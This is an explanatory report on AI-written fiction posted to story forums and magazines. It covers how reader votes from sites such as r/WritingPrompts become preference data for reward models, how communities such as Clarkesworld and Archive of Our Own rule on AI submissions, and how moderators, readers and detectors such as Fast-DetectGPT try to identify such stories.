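# AI-Written Stories in Online Writing Communities and the Vote Data Built on Them

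## Story forums, votes and the preference data made from them

An AI-written story is fiction whose text came mainly from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether or not the poster says so. Since late 2022, people have posted such stories to online communities where amateurs publish fiction and readers vote on it. Machine learning researchers copy stories and vote counts from these communities to train models that predict which of two stories people would rather read. An AI-written story that wins votes can therefore enter a dataset as an example of good human writing, or cause a human-written story to be labeled the worse example. How much damage this does depends on how the forums work and what data researchers take from them.

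### How a prompt forum works

The clearest example is r/WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 18.9 million subscribers and over a million stories. One user posts a prompt, usually a premise of a sentence or two, such as a young wizard casting an old spell to raise an ancestor and getting a monster. Other users reply with stories. The forum reserves direct replies for stories and poems, so readers see competing responses to the same premise listed together. A prompt usually gets few stories. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) used 97,223 prompts, which had an average of 2.8 stories each and a standard deviation of 4.1. This suggests that a few prompts drew many stories and a great many drew only one.

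Logged-in readers can vote once on each post or reply, either up or down. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) defines the Score as upvotes minus downvotes. Some datasets add one to this figure, according to *VPO* (2024), presumably for the upvote that Reddit gives every author by default. The Score affects who sees the story. Comments with the highest Score appear at the top by default, according to *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site. Pew Research Center (2016) noted that a comment with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on the reader's settings.

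A reply's Score therefore depends partly on its earlier votes. Early replies collect votes while they have little competition, and those votes keep them near the top, where more people read them. Reddit introduced an ordering called "Best" to deal with this. It estimates the share of upvotes a comment would get if everybody voted, with a cautious adjustment when few people have. A blog analysis, Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019), argues that the earliest comments stay on top anyway. Whether or not that is right, a story's Score reflects both its quality and how early and how visibly it appeared.

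Other story communities have different rules, so a vote there means something slightly different. On r/nosleep, a horror forum, readers must treat every story as true. They comment in character and upvote their favourites, according to Writer's Digest's *Reddit for Writers*. On r/HFY, short for "Humanity, Fuck Yeah", authors post science fiction in which humans prove remarkable, often in long series and without a shared prompt. Royal Road is a separate site for novels published chapter by chapter. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) use its follower counts to measure what readers like. Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a non-profit archive of fan fiction where readers can leave "kudos" but cannot downvote a work.

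The prompt forum is especially useful for building datasets because several people respond to the same premise. Elsewhere, researchers have to create a shared premise themselves. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) grouped stories from the Chinese site Douban by genre or author and drew pairs from the same group. For each pair, a language model wrote a premise that would fit both stories, which neither author had seen. The researchers counted the story with more readers as the better one, producing about 6,000 comparisons.

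### From two Scores to a preference pair

Suppose two people write stories for the same prompt, and when a researcher collects the page, one story has a Score of 120 and the other a Score of 40. The researcher stores the prompt with both stories, labeling the first "chosen" and the second "rejected". Collections of these preference pairs are used to train a reward model, which gives a text a number predicting how much readers would like it.

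The preference data pairs answers to the same prompt because raw Scores depend partly on how many people saw the prompt. A Score of 40 under a prompt that few people opened may be a better result than 120 under one that reached the front page, and pairing removes most of that difference. *UniCreative* (2026) similarly argues that a judge's "8 out of 10" is ambiguous without something fixed to compare it with, which fiction lacks because it has no correct answer.

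Converting Scores into preference pairs discards the size of the gap between them, so a pair scored 120 and 40 gets the same label as one scored 1,200 and 40. The method in *VPO* recovers some of this information by using the two Scores to compute a target probability that readers prefer the first text, so the training signal depends on how lopsided the vote was. It is harder to recover how divided voters were over a single text, because its Score is only upvotes minus downvotes. A Score of 120 could come from 125 upvotes and 5 downvotes or from 520 and 400.

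Posting time is the more serious problem, because a story posted six hours earlier has had six more hours to collect votes. The usual remedy comes from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of 2022, which *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes as 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits on subjects from cooking to legal advice. In that dataset, a comment counts as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher. In the example, the researcher keeps the pair if the story that scored 120 appeared in the evening and the one that scored 40 appeared at noon. If the order was reversed, the researcher discards the pair, since the head start might explain the gap.

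Fein and colleagues extended the timing rule to r/WritingPrompts and added a floor of 10 upvotes and a minimum gap of 25%. The 120–40 pair easily meets both requirements. The researchers' tests suggest that the timing rule helps. Reward models trained on pairs without it levelled off at 65% agreement with readers' choices, compared with 70% for models trained with it, though the second group also became strongly biased towards longer stories.

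A well-liked story also tends to appear in more than one pair. For *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) paired r/WritingPrompts stories that had 50 or more upvotes with stories that had zero or fewer under the same prompt. (Their "upvotes" must be Scores, since a count of upvotes cannot fall below zero.) This produced 116,971 pairs from 63,929 stories. Only 18,093 of the stories were on the high side, so each was the winner in about six and a half pairs on average. Any mistake about who wrote a popular story would be repeated in every pair that includes it.

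### The Bradley–Terry loss and what a reward model is for

Most reward models learn from pairs through a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 proposed a way to infer strengths from the outcomes of paired comparisons. The model reads each story separately and gives it one number, the reward $r$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

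Here $r_{\text{chosen}}$ is the number the model gave the story with the higher Score, and $r_{\text{rejected}}$ is the number it gave the other. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the difference $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$ into the model's probability that readers prefer the chosen story. The loss, $\mathcal{L}$, is the negative log of that probability, so it is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

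If the model gives both stories the same reward, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it gives the 120-point story 2.0 and the 40-point story 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the two rewards are swapped, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. The size of the correction to the difference is one minus the probability, so it is 0.18 when the model already had the pair right and 0.82 when it had it backwards. Pairs that contradict what the model has learned so far therefore affect it most, and a mislabelled pair affects it as much as a correct one would.

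The Scores determine which story goes into which slot, but they do not appear in the formula. Adding 10 to every reward would leave every loss unchanged, so a reward of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with another story's reward.

Chen and colleagues instead used a margin ranking loss, which penalises the model unless it scores the higher-voted story above the other by at least a fixed amount (0.3 in their case). Their model ranked the higher-voted story first in 74% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The vote gap in these pairs was very wide, so either the votes are quite noisy or the model, which was small by today's standards, missed much of what readers respond to, and probably both are true.

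A trained reward model has two main uses. The simpler one is ranking drafts, which engineers call best-of-N sampling. A writing model produces N stories for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. This does not change the writing model. Fein and colleagues ranked 64 drafts for each of 40 prompts this way, then asked crowd-workers to compare the highest-ranked draft with the lowest.

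The second use, reinforcement learning, does change the writing model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the writing model generates a group of answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. A penalty keeps the writing model from drifting too far from where it started. Whatever the reward model learned from the votes, whether good taste or a bias toward length, passes into the writing.

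Votes can also influence a writing model without a reward model, by determining which stories it is trained on. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) ranks r/WritingPrompts replies by comment score, keeps the high-scoring ones and trains a story generator on 25,000 of them. During reinforcement learning, another language model, Google's Gemini, compares the stories.

Researchers accept votes as a measure of story quality partly because votes are free and plentiful, and partly because written criteria work badly for fiction. Spangher and colleagues compared models trained directly on human preferences with models limited to explicit criteria in seven fields, including mathematics, law and journalism. The models limited to explicit criteria fell furthest behind in creative writing and peer review. This is a reason to use real readers' votes, and also to consider who cast them and who wrote the stories.

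### The corpora from before chatbots

The practice began with a corpus that made no use of votes. For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), Fan, Lewis and Dauphin of Facebook's AI research laboratory downloaded three years of r/WritingPrompts and kept 303,358 stories, averaging about 734 words. They removed posts by automated accounts, deleted posts, moderators' comments and anything under 30 words. They wanted to teach a model to write a story from a premise, and the forum paired premises with stories. The corpus became a standard resource, and later datasets have reused its prompts, stories or list of posts.

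Votes came into use as training data a few years later, at first for general-purpose assistants. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) took pairs of Reddit comment threads that differed only in the last comment and labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as "better". These pairs were a cheap way to train a model before it learned from a much smaller set of paid human judgements. Reddit may not be the best source of such pairs. Wang and colleagues trained identical models on 800,000 pairs each from Reddit, Quora and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the Reddit version scored 77.0% and the Stack Exchange version 84.4%. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, however, and a forum that is good at picking correct answers may not be as good at picking stories. In October 2022, StoryER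 used votes on fiction specifically, all of them on stories from before December 2019.

### What "contamination" can mean

Contamination is the presence of AI-written stories, or votes on them, in data that researchers treat as a record of human writing and taste. People use the word loosely for several problems that need different solutions.

The clearest case of contaminated data is an AI-written story posted under a human user's name. The text is not human writing, and everyone who votes on it is rating machine prose.

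An AI-assisted story is one by a person who used a language model for part of the work, such as outlining or editing. *Policy Update AI Editing Update*, a rule of the writers' discussion board Writers Sanctum, forbids members to have AI write their posts but allows it for grammar, translation and basic editing, and does not count an ordinary spelling checker as AI. The rule covers forum posts, not fiction, but anyone who labels stories has to draw the same sort of line. The line is a matter of convention, and two careful people could draw it in different places. Whether an AI-assisted story contaminates a dataset depends on what the dataset is for. A machine-polished paragraph is a bigger problem for a study of human prose style than for a study of which plots readers enjoy.

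Votes cast by automated accounts can make the label wrong even when both stories are entirely human-written. In the 120–40 pair, 81 automated upvotes for the weaker story would swap "chosen" and "rejected", or 120 if the dataset required a 25% gap. Reddit forbids vote manipulation, but vote totals alone cannot show whether any of it went undetected, and software that examines prose cannot detect it either.

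For the first two problems, researchers and forum users usually use 30 November 2022 as the cutoff, when OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website. Some people already had paid access to capable language models, but now anyone with a browser could produce a passable story in under a minute and paste it into a reply box.

The story datasets show the shift. In 2018, Fan and colleagues had their models generate 150 words at a time for human judges, about a fifth of the length of an average forum story. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Chen and colleagues still wrote that machine-generated stories often suffer from incoherence and human ones usually do not, and they trained a version of their model on deliberately broken stories to detect incoherence. Then Huang and colleagues, a team of three, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write 206,226 stories of roughly 500 words from the forum's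 own prompts, instructing it to write something that Reddit users would upvote. They compared these with 272,600 human stories, about a third more, which the forum's members had taken three years to write. The team published the stories as a labelled research dataset, but nothing in the method would have stopped someone from posting them instead.

The date is a convenient but approximate cutoff. It marks when mass posting of machine-made stories became easy, which is earlier than when it became common, and a few such stories surely predate it. A dataset may also split near the turn of 2023 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Fein and colleagues split theirs there to keep test stories from overlapping with their training set. Automated voting is older than chatbots, so an early date does not rule it out. A story's date shows only when the text was written, while its Score was recorded when the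 page was scraped, which may have been years later.

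## How story communities have ruled on AI-written submissions

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that pays its authors and considers stories from anyone, stopped accepting submissions on 20 February 2023 because it had received so many AI-written stories. ChatGPT had been released less than three months earlier. Before October 2022, the magazine's editor, Neil Clarke, had banned fewer than 25 people a month. According to Fast Company Middle East (2023), he banned 50 in December, just under 120 in January and more than 500 in February before the month was over. These totals include people who submitted plagiarised stories, the magazine's usual problem before chatbots.

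Clarke described the trend in a blog post preserved in the AI Incident Database as *A Concerning Trend* (2023). By mid-February, 38% of the month's submissions had ended in a ban. On the 20th, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and he closed the magazine to submissions. In a later radio interview, transcribed in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023), he put the month's total at 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, or 42% machine-written. He blamed online advice about making quick money with ChatGPT, some of which listed magazines to try.

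None of these stories came close to publication. Clarke called them significantly worse than most of what he had seen in 17 years of editing. He worried about the volume, because only a handful of people read every submission and the real ones were getting lost.

### Clarkesworld since the closure

The magazine reopened in March 2023, and the AI-written stories kept coming. According to Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (2024), they made up about half of monthly submissions in June 2024. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) counted 14,805 submissions for 2025, or 1,233 a month, excluding AI-written stories whose senders he had banned. The monthly average was roughly 130 higher than in 2024. Submissions he found suspicious, but not certain enough to justify a ban, rose by about the same number. If both figures are right, the suspicious stories account for all of the growth.

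The early waves of AI-written submissions were fully machine-generated and came from outside the United States. Clarke now sees more partly generated stories, and the United States has become their main source. He gave the same account in a March 2026 interview with the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, titled *AI 시대 문학을 보는 두 시선…‘클락스월드 편집장’과 ‘루미너리북스 CTO’* (roughly, "Two views of literature in the AI age").

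The "suspicious" category comes from Clarke's rebuilt process, in which software he wrote diverts doubtful stories into a separate queue that only he reads. He bans the sender if he is certain that a story is generated or plagiarised. If he is, in his words, only 99% convinced, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer attention next time. If he thinks the software got it wrong, he returns the story to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of these. A wrongly diverted author faces at most a delay, which can last from hours to a couple of weeks.

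Clarke's numbers are the longest public record of AI-written fiction submitted to one publication, but they rest on one editor's judgment. He keeps his methods secret to stop spammers from adapting to them, so nobody else can check his error rate. A magazine that pays is also a different target from a forum that offers only votes, so the 42% and "about half" figures for Clarkesworld's inbox can't be read as estimates for r/WritingPrompts.

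### Outright bans

Clarkesworld bans AI-assisted stories as well as AI-written ones. According to the guidelines Clarke quotes, the magazine does not accept stories "translated, written, developed, or assisted by these tools", and every author must declare that a story complies. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that he never expected the wording to keep generated stories out, and that it was meant to make the magazine's position plain.

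The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which runs the Nebula Awards, adopted a similar rule in December 2025. It first announced that it would exclude works written wholly with a language model, then extended the exclusion to works written partly with one after people in the field protested.

Reddit has no blanket rule against AI-generated posts, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's Interesting as Fuck Community Rules That AI-Generated Video Is Not Interesting*, so volunteer moderators set and enforce the policy in each forum, or subreddit. In the summer of 2023, a moderator of r/WritingPrompts summarized its policy as "you are not allowed to use AI in this subreddit" and said that anyone who did would be banned. The text of the rule may have changed since.

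The statement comes from *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025), for which Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators within a year of ChatGPT's launch. They started with the largest subreddits, picked those whose rules restricted AI or could be read that way, and wrote to the moderators of 60 of them. They also recruited through social media and asked moderators to pass the invitation on. The fifteen moderators together ran more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million subscribers. The interviews took place by call, email or Reddit message and averaged 71 minutes. Because the researchers sought out communities that restrict AI, the interviews are good evidence of why moderators ban it, but not of how many communities want a ban.

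Nine of the fifteen objected to the quality of AI-generated posts, which they found vague, inaccurate or off-topic. Ten objected that such posts harm the community, for example by replacing conversation between people. Eight had seen malicious uses, such as spam attacks and automated accounts that post constantly to build a reputation.

The r/WritingPrompts moderator's main reason was instead that the forum exists for writers to practise, and somebody who pastes a prompt into ChatGPT is not practising. A forum that bans AI-written stories because they are bad might relent once they are good, but better models would not remove this reason for a ban. The moderator also rejected the argument that ChatGPT is one more writing tool and that banning it is like banning a spellchecker.

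Other moderators in the interviews were more permissive. One from r/changemyview, a debating forum, would accept a post that was "sufficiently" the poster's own words with some polish from ChatGPT. One from r/AskHistorians saw nothing wrong with a German-speaking expert writing an answer in German and having ChatGPT translate it. Clarkesworld would reject a story produced that way.

Sufficient Velocity, a forum for serial fiction, shows how awkward a ban is to enforce. In *Proposing a ban on AI-generated content*, its staff explain that they had already tried to ban stories written mainly by AI, because they felt that the person posting such a story was not really its author. But they did not want to start a witch hunt by assuming that an author who denied using AI was lying, and they pointed to cases elsewhere that had gone badly. The thread is a proposal, and it is unclear whether the forum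 adopted it or in what words.

Uncertainty about whether a story is AI-written is a bigger problem for a forum than for a magazine. Clarke rejects nearly everything he receives (179 stories, or 1.2%, reached the second round in 2025), so he can turn down a doubtful story without accusing anybody. A moderator who removes a story from a public thread is accusing its author, and the author's readers may see it. Lloyd and colleagues found that moderators were well aware of this and made such decisions carefully. Forum moderators will probably let through stories that Clarke would reject, even under the same rule.

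### Disclosure, and no restriction

Some communities let people post AI-generated work as long as they say so. Members who dislike it can then skip it, and members who use AI don't have to lie about it. Another approach is to give AI-generated work its own forum. 404 Media describes a dispute over AI-generated pictures in an art subreddit that eased partly because somebody started a new subreddit for such pictures.

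Archive of Our Own is the best-known story site that does not restrict AI-written stories. In 2023 the Organization for Transformative Works, which runs it, said that AI-generated fanworks fall within its mandate. The archive exists to preserve fan fiction of every kind, regardless of quality, so on this view it should not reject a work because of the tools a fan used. Authors can use free-form tags to label a work as AI-generated, but they do not have to.

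Many of the archive's writers were angry, partly because they suspected that AI companies had taken their stories from the archive as training data without asking, and the archive now seemed willing to host the resulting AI-written stories. A moderator of a creative subreddit gave Lloyd and colleagues the same reason for a ban, describing a duty to support artists and authors whose work had been used to train the models without credit or payment. The two organisations differ more in their purpose than in their views on AI, and a forum for practising a craft can reasonably reject a story that an archive for preserving everything accepts. Whether the archive has changed its position since 2023 is unclear.

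This sorting also leaves out r/nosleep, r/HFY, Royal Road and Wattpad, because it remains unconfirmed what their rules said at which dates. Anyone who wants to use votes from these sites needs to know what the rules were when people posted the stories.

### How common AI rules are on Reddit

For *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected the published rules of more than 300,000 subreddits from across Reddit in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared both times, the number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 (0.6%) to 2,808 (1.2%).

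There were too many rules to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to decide whether each subreddit's rules covered AI. They compared its answers with human labels and rewrote the instructions over several rounds until the agreement score rose from 0.7 to 0.95. Early on, the model mistakenly counted a recipe forum's ban on bots as a rule about AI.

The 1.2% is low mainly because most subreddits are small and have no rules. Of the 99,969 that publish rules, 4,251 (about 4%) had one about AI in November 2024. AI rules are more common in large subreddits. In the largest 1% of subreddits, the share with an AI rule rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. r/WritingPrompts, which had 17 million subscribers in 2023, belongs in that group.

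AI rules are also more common in some kinds of community than in others. Among subreddits that publish rules, about 20% of those devoted to art had an AI rule, compared with about 17% of those devoted to celebrities and about 1% of support forums. The figure was about 6% for communities built around members sharing content, a broad group that covers about half of all subreddits with rules, and 2% for the rest. These percentages are approximate because they are calculated here from the study's rounded breakdowns of subreddits with and without AI rules. The study has no separate category for fiction. The nearest guide is that story forums are content-sharing communities and often large, both of which make a rule more likely.

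The researchers also sorted 4,458 individual rules by what they demand:

| Type of rule | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Unqualified ban | 55% |
| Ban with exceptions or conditions | 24% |
| Disclosure required | 18% |

Unqualified bans alone are about three times as common as disclosure rules. The researchers suggest that a ban is easier to write than a policy that allows AI in some circumstances. About 28% of the rules concerned low-quality content, and stated worries about quality or effort were more common than worries about spam, ethics or accuracy.

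These numbers are limited evidence about fiction for two reasons. Many of the rules are about pictures, with 31% mentioning images and 30% mentioning art, so the rise in AI rules is partly a reaction to image generators, which have little to do with story forums. The study also covers only the rules listed in a subreddit's official rules section, so it would miss a ban announced in a pinned post. The true figure is probably somewhat higher for forums with active moderators.

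### What each kind of rule does to later data

A forum's rule on AI-written stories affects any dataset that researchers copy from it. Suppose a forum has no rule, and 100 of the 1,000 stories people post there are AI-written. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) All 100 stay up unlabeled, so 10% of the supposedly human stories in the researcher's dataset are AI-written, and the researcher can't tell from the forum which ones they are.

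Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 stories are AI-written. If the forum bans such stories and moderators catch 60 without removing any human-written story by mistake, 40 of the remaining 940 are AI-written, so contamination falls from 10% to 4.3%. If the forum instead requires a tag and 60 of the 100 posters comply, a researcher who drops the tagged stories also has 940 left, 40 of them AI-written. On this measure, a ban and a tag do equally well if moderators catch as many stories as posters would have disclosed.

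The forum loses the other 60 stories under the ban but keeps them under the tag, labelled and with the votes that real readers gave them. A researcher could use them to test a detector or to see how readers treat AI-written stories. Tagged stories are much better than nothing for these purposes, though people who disclose may write differently from people who hide their use of AI, and readers who see the tag may vote based on it.

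The 40 AI-written stories that survive a ban are also harder to detect than those removed. Moderators either did not recognise them or could not be sure enough to act, so the stories left are the ones that read most like human writing. A detector that catches 90% of ordinary chatbot output will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the AI-written stories still on the forum.

A ban also gives posters a reason to hide their use of AI. Someone who used a model to smooth a few paragraphs might say so on a forum that asks for a tag, but on r/WritingPrompts, where the moderators treat all use of AI alike, saying so would risk a ban. Writers who would have disclosed their AI use therefore stay silent, as do people who paste in whole stories, and the community loses the information about who used AI and how.

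Moderators will sometimes remove human-written stories too. In the example, wrongly removing 18 of the 900 human-written stories would leave contamination almost unchanged at 4.3%. But a prompt on r/WritingPrompts usually gets only a few stories, so each mistaken removal can eliminate a large share of the prompt's story pairs. If a prompt has three stories, removing one reduces the possible pairs from three to one.

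The date of copying also affects which stories a dataset contains. A copy made an hour after a story appears may include an AI-written story that a moderator deletes that evening, but a copy made a year later will not. Comparing an early copy with a late one would show which stories disappeared but not why, since moderators remove stories for many reasons and authors delete their own.

Forums also rarely make it easy to find out when a rule began. The ban at r/WritingPrompts was in force by the summer of 2023, but stories posted between ChatGPT's release and the start of the ban may have faced no rule on AI. The two collections by Lloyd and colleagues could help date such rules, since they show which subreddits had an AI rule in July 2023 and in November 2024, and the researchers have said that they will release the data.

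A dataset that combines several communities also combines their definitions of AI writing. A story that its author wrote in German and translated with ChatGPT violates Clarkesworld's rules but would be unremarkable on Archive of Our Own. If a researcher treats whatever a community permitted as human-written, the story's label depends on where its author posted it. Clarke keeps a separate category for stories that he suspects, but cannot prove, are AI-written. That is a better model for a dataset than a plain human-or-machine label, because it records the doubt and lets users of the data decide how to handle it.

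## How moderators and readers try to identify AI-written stories

To enforce any rule on AI-written stories, a community has to identify them, and people who post them often don't admit it. Moderators and readers have tried methods ranging from experienced judgment to software that measures how predictable each word is. Every method misses some AI-written stories and flags some human-written ones.

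A detection method's true positive rate is the share of AI-written stories it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written stories it flags. Suppose a forum has 1,000 stories, 100 of them AI-written, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 AI-written stories and 9 human-written ones, so one in eleven flagged stories is human-written. If only 10 of the 1,000 stories were AI-written, the same detector would flag 9 of them and about 10 human-written stories, so more than half of the flagged stories would be human-written. A false positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that a flagged story is 99% likely to be AI-written.

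Most detection software gives each story a score, and the user picks the cutoff above which a story counts as machine-written. A higher cutoff wrongly flags fewer human-written stories but misses more AI-written ones. The false positive rate for a particular forum is fairly easy to measure, because almost everything posted there before ChatGPT's release is human-written. The true positive rate is harder to measure, since nobody has a list of the AI-written stories that people posted without saying so. Researchers usually test on stories they generate themselves, which may be easier to catch than stories that a poster has edited to avoid detection.

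### What readers and moderators look for

The Reddit moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed had no reliable detection software at the time and used their own judgment. They looked at the style of a post and then at the account behind it. They were suspicious of long posts in quick succession and of polished text from someone whose earlier writing looked nothing like it. The researchers concluded that these checks took a lot of time and were often inaccurate.

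A new account has no earlier work to compare a story with, and an established writer's work may have changed because they improved or switched genres. Posting speed is also unreliable, because someone who posts five chapters in a day may have spent a year writing them.

Fan fiction readers have compiled more detailed lists. A linguistics student anonymously published the guide *Spotting AI-Written Fanfiction* in December 2025 after collecting examples for about ten months. The student's strongest sign is a chapter that splits one scene into short blocks, each with its own emotional conclusion, as if someone had stitched together several chatbot replies. Other signs are constant "not X, just Y" constructions, adjectives such as "unreadable" and "unspoken", similes that make no sense, and a character trait that the story keeps introducing as if for the first time. The student treats rapid posting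 as only weak supporting evidence because some people write a lot before posting any of it.

The guide has no known error rate. Its examples come from stories that the student assumed were entirely AI-written, so if some were not, the list includes the habits of human authors. The student concedes that some prolific fan writers resemble chatbots because they absorbed the same online prose that the models learned from, and warns readers that one or two signs prove nothing. But the guide tells readers not to accept hyperfocus from ADHD as an explanation for fast posting once all the other signs are present, which leaves an accused author with little defense. It also advises readers to withhold praise from stories that they recognize as AI-written, so a human-written story that they misidentify loses votes because of its style.

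Some readers are much better than others at identifying AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid people to label 300 English non-fiction articles as human-written or machine-written and explain why. Those who often used chatbots for their own writing did very well without any training. The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, even though some had been reworded to evade detection. Most of the detection software the researchers tried did worse. The readers relied heavily on words that chatbots use unusually often, but they also noticed traits such as formality and a lack of originality.

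This is the best evidence that careful people can identify machine-written text, but it does not carry over easily to a story forum. The texts were articles, and a clumsy simile or odd phrase is more likely to be deliberate in fiction. A forum would also need people with time to read the stories. At 240 words a minute, five people would need about 255 hours in total to each read 1,000 stories of 734 words, the average length on r/WritingPrompts.

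### The Claude label on Archive of Our Own

In June 2026, fan fiction readers publicised a kind of evidence of AI use that does not rely on judging prose style. The dispute centred on *Heated Rivalry*, a television series adapted from Rachel Reid's hockey romance novels. According to Kayti Burt's Fansplaining article *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic's AI Reckoning*, Archive of Our Own had about 300 works based on the series in November 2025 and over 40,000 by July 2026. Many of the readers were new to fan fiction, and some pressed authors for faster updates.

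In the spring, readers accused one of the fandom's most-read authors of secretly using AI. They cited the author's posting speed and details that fans associate with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, such as the number 47 and the name Marcus. The author denied it, and in April announced that a popular story would no longer continue in public because writing had stopped being fun. Many readers sent messages of support.

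On 29 June, an anonymous account on X released a 25-page document titled "Fandom Has a Hidden Generative AI Problem". It reports that when someone copies a reply from Claude and pastes it straight into the archive's rich-text editor, the text brings hidden formatting code (HTML) with it, including a label with Claude's name. The label doesn't show in the story, but anyone can find it in the page's code. The document came with a "site skin", display instructions that readers can install to turn a page red when the label is present.

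The document listed 38 works that contained the label. Most of the attention went to the *Heated Rivalry* stories, some of which were popular, but the list also included works based on *The Pitt*, *Pluribus* and *Stranger Things*. One story by the author who had denied using AI contained the label twice. Two other stories contained it 122 and 402 times.

Accounts of the list differ slightly. AInauten News' *When A.I. Invaded ‘Heated Rivalry’ Fan Fiction, the Meltdown Was Epic*, a summary of a New York Times article of 30 July, describes all 38 as popular *Heated Rivalry* stories. Burt's account is probably right, because it is more detailed and names the other series. The Times article may not be an independent check on hers. Fansplaining's *Lessons From a Heated Media Rivalry* reports that the Times reporter bought access to Burt's article ten days earlier and then used the same examples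 and figures. A Times spokesperson replied that the article was based on independent research and interviews.

The label is very good evidence that some of a story's text went directly from Claude to the archive. The technology site The Verge reproduced the effect in its own tests, according to a summary of its report in AInauten News' *The fanfiction community is at war with AI — and itself* (2026). The label is much weaker evidence that Claude wrote the story. If an author had Claude proofread a chapter and pasted the corrected version into the archive, the label would be the same as if Claude had written the chapter from scratch. The same would be true if the author's editor or translator used Claude. The story with 402 labels probably contains a lot of text that came out of Claude, but the labels don't show who originally wrote it.

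Several authors gave this sort of explanation. One said they had used Claude only to proofread and format, and another said they had used AI in place of a beta reader, a volunteer who comments on a fan writer's drafts. Outsiders can't check these accounts. The label covers both AI-written and AI-assisted stories, as this report uses those terms, without separating them.

The label also misses most AI use. The Verge found that it can disappear if the text passes through Google Docs, Word or another editor, and other chatbots do not leave it. In a Pew survey from February 2026 that Burt cites, only 6% of Americans used Claude, though she notes that its use probably rose afterwards. The document acknowledged that the absence of the label proves nothing. Publishing the method also showed everyone how to avoid the label, so it is likely to be more informative for stories posted before 29 June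 2026 than for later ones.

Its authors had asked readers not to harass anyone they named, but some did. The writer who said they had used Claude for proofreading received death threats and temporarily turned off comments. Over the next week, more *Heated Rivalry* authors deleted their stories or made them private. The author whose story contained the label twice became a focus of the anger, and readers who had defended them felt betrayed. Another author had already deleted a story after fans found what looked like an instruction to a chatbot in the text, which careless pasting can also leave behind.

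Allegra Rosenberg, a fandom scholar and fan fiction writer, wrote in a newsletter from The Cut that fans resent AI-assisted stories because they attract eager readers and raise their authors' standing. She added that some fans objected to coverage that traced the problem to one document, since disputes about plagiarism and celebrity authors are much older. According to Fansplaining, publishers now look for new authors in fan fiction, which gives writers a commercial reason to post quickly, gather a following and conceal their use of AI.

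Suspicious readers were at least partly right about the author who had denied using AI, which is a problem for moderators who want to take denials at face value, as the staff of Sufficient Velocity did. But one confirmed suspicion is weak evidence that the cues are accurate. Fans noticed the number 47 in that author's work because they were already looking for it, and nobody has counted how many human authors also use it.

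### Scores based on word probabilities

Statistical detectors examine the words themselves. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one, usually a likely one. A detector can do the same calculation on a finished story to measure how probable each token was given the text before it. People use improbable words more often than chatbots do.

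Raw predictability is a poor guide, however, because a plain description of breakfast is predictable whoever wrote it, and a battle between characters with invented names is hard to predict even if a chatbot wrote it. Fast-DetectGPT, which Guangsheng Bao and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by comparing the predictability of the story's words with that of other words a model might have put in the same places.

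The detector first runs the story through a language model and records the probability of each token. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives an extremely small number, so the detector adds their logarithms instead. The total, $\log p(x)$, is negative, and it is closer to zero when the story is more predictable to the model.

Next, the detector goes back to each position and draws alternative tokens from the model's own probabilities, keeping the original story as the text that comes before. Drawing one alternative at every position gives a complete set of substitutes, which has a log-probability of its own. Many such sets give a mean, $\tilde{\mu}$, and a standard deviation, $\tilde{\sigma}$, which measures how widely their log-probabilities vary. The score is the distance between the real story and the average set of substitutes, measured in standard deviations:

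$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

In an invented example, a 400-token passage has an average log-probability of −2.3, the substitutes average −2.5, and the standard deviation at each position is 2. The passage's total is −920 and the substitutes' mean total is −1,000. If the positions vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √400, or 40. The score is 80 ÷ 40 = 2, so the passage's words are noticeably more predictable than the model's random draws. A human-written passage would usually score lower, because its author chose more words to which the model assigns low probability.

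The method works because chatbots choose likely words more often than random draws from the model's probabilities would. A program that picked every token in proportion to those probabilities would score about zero on average.

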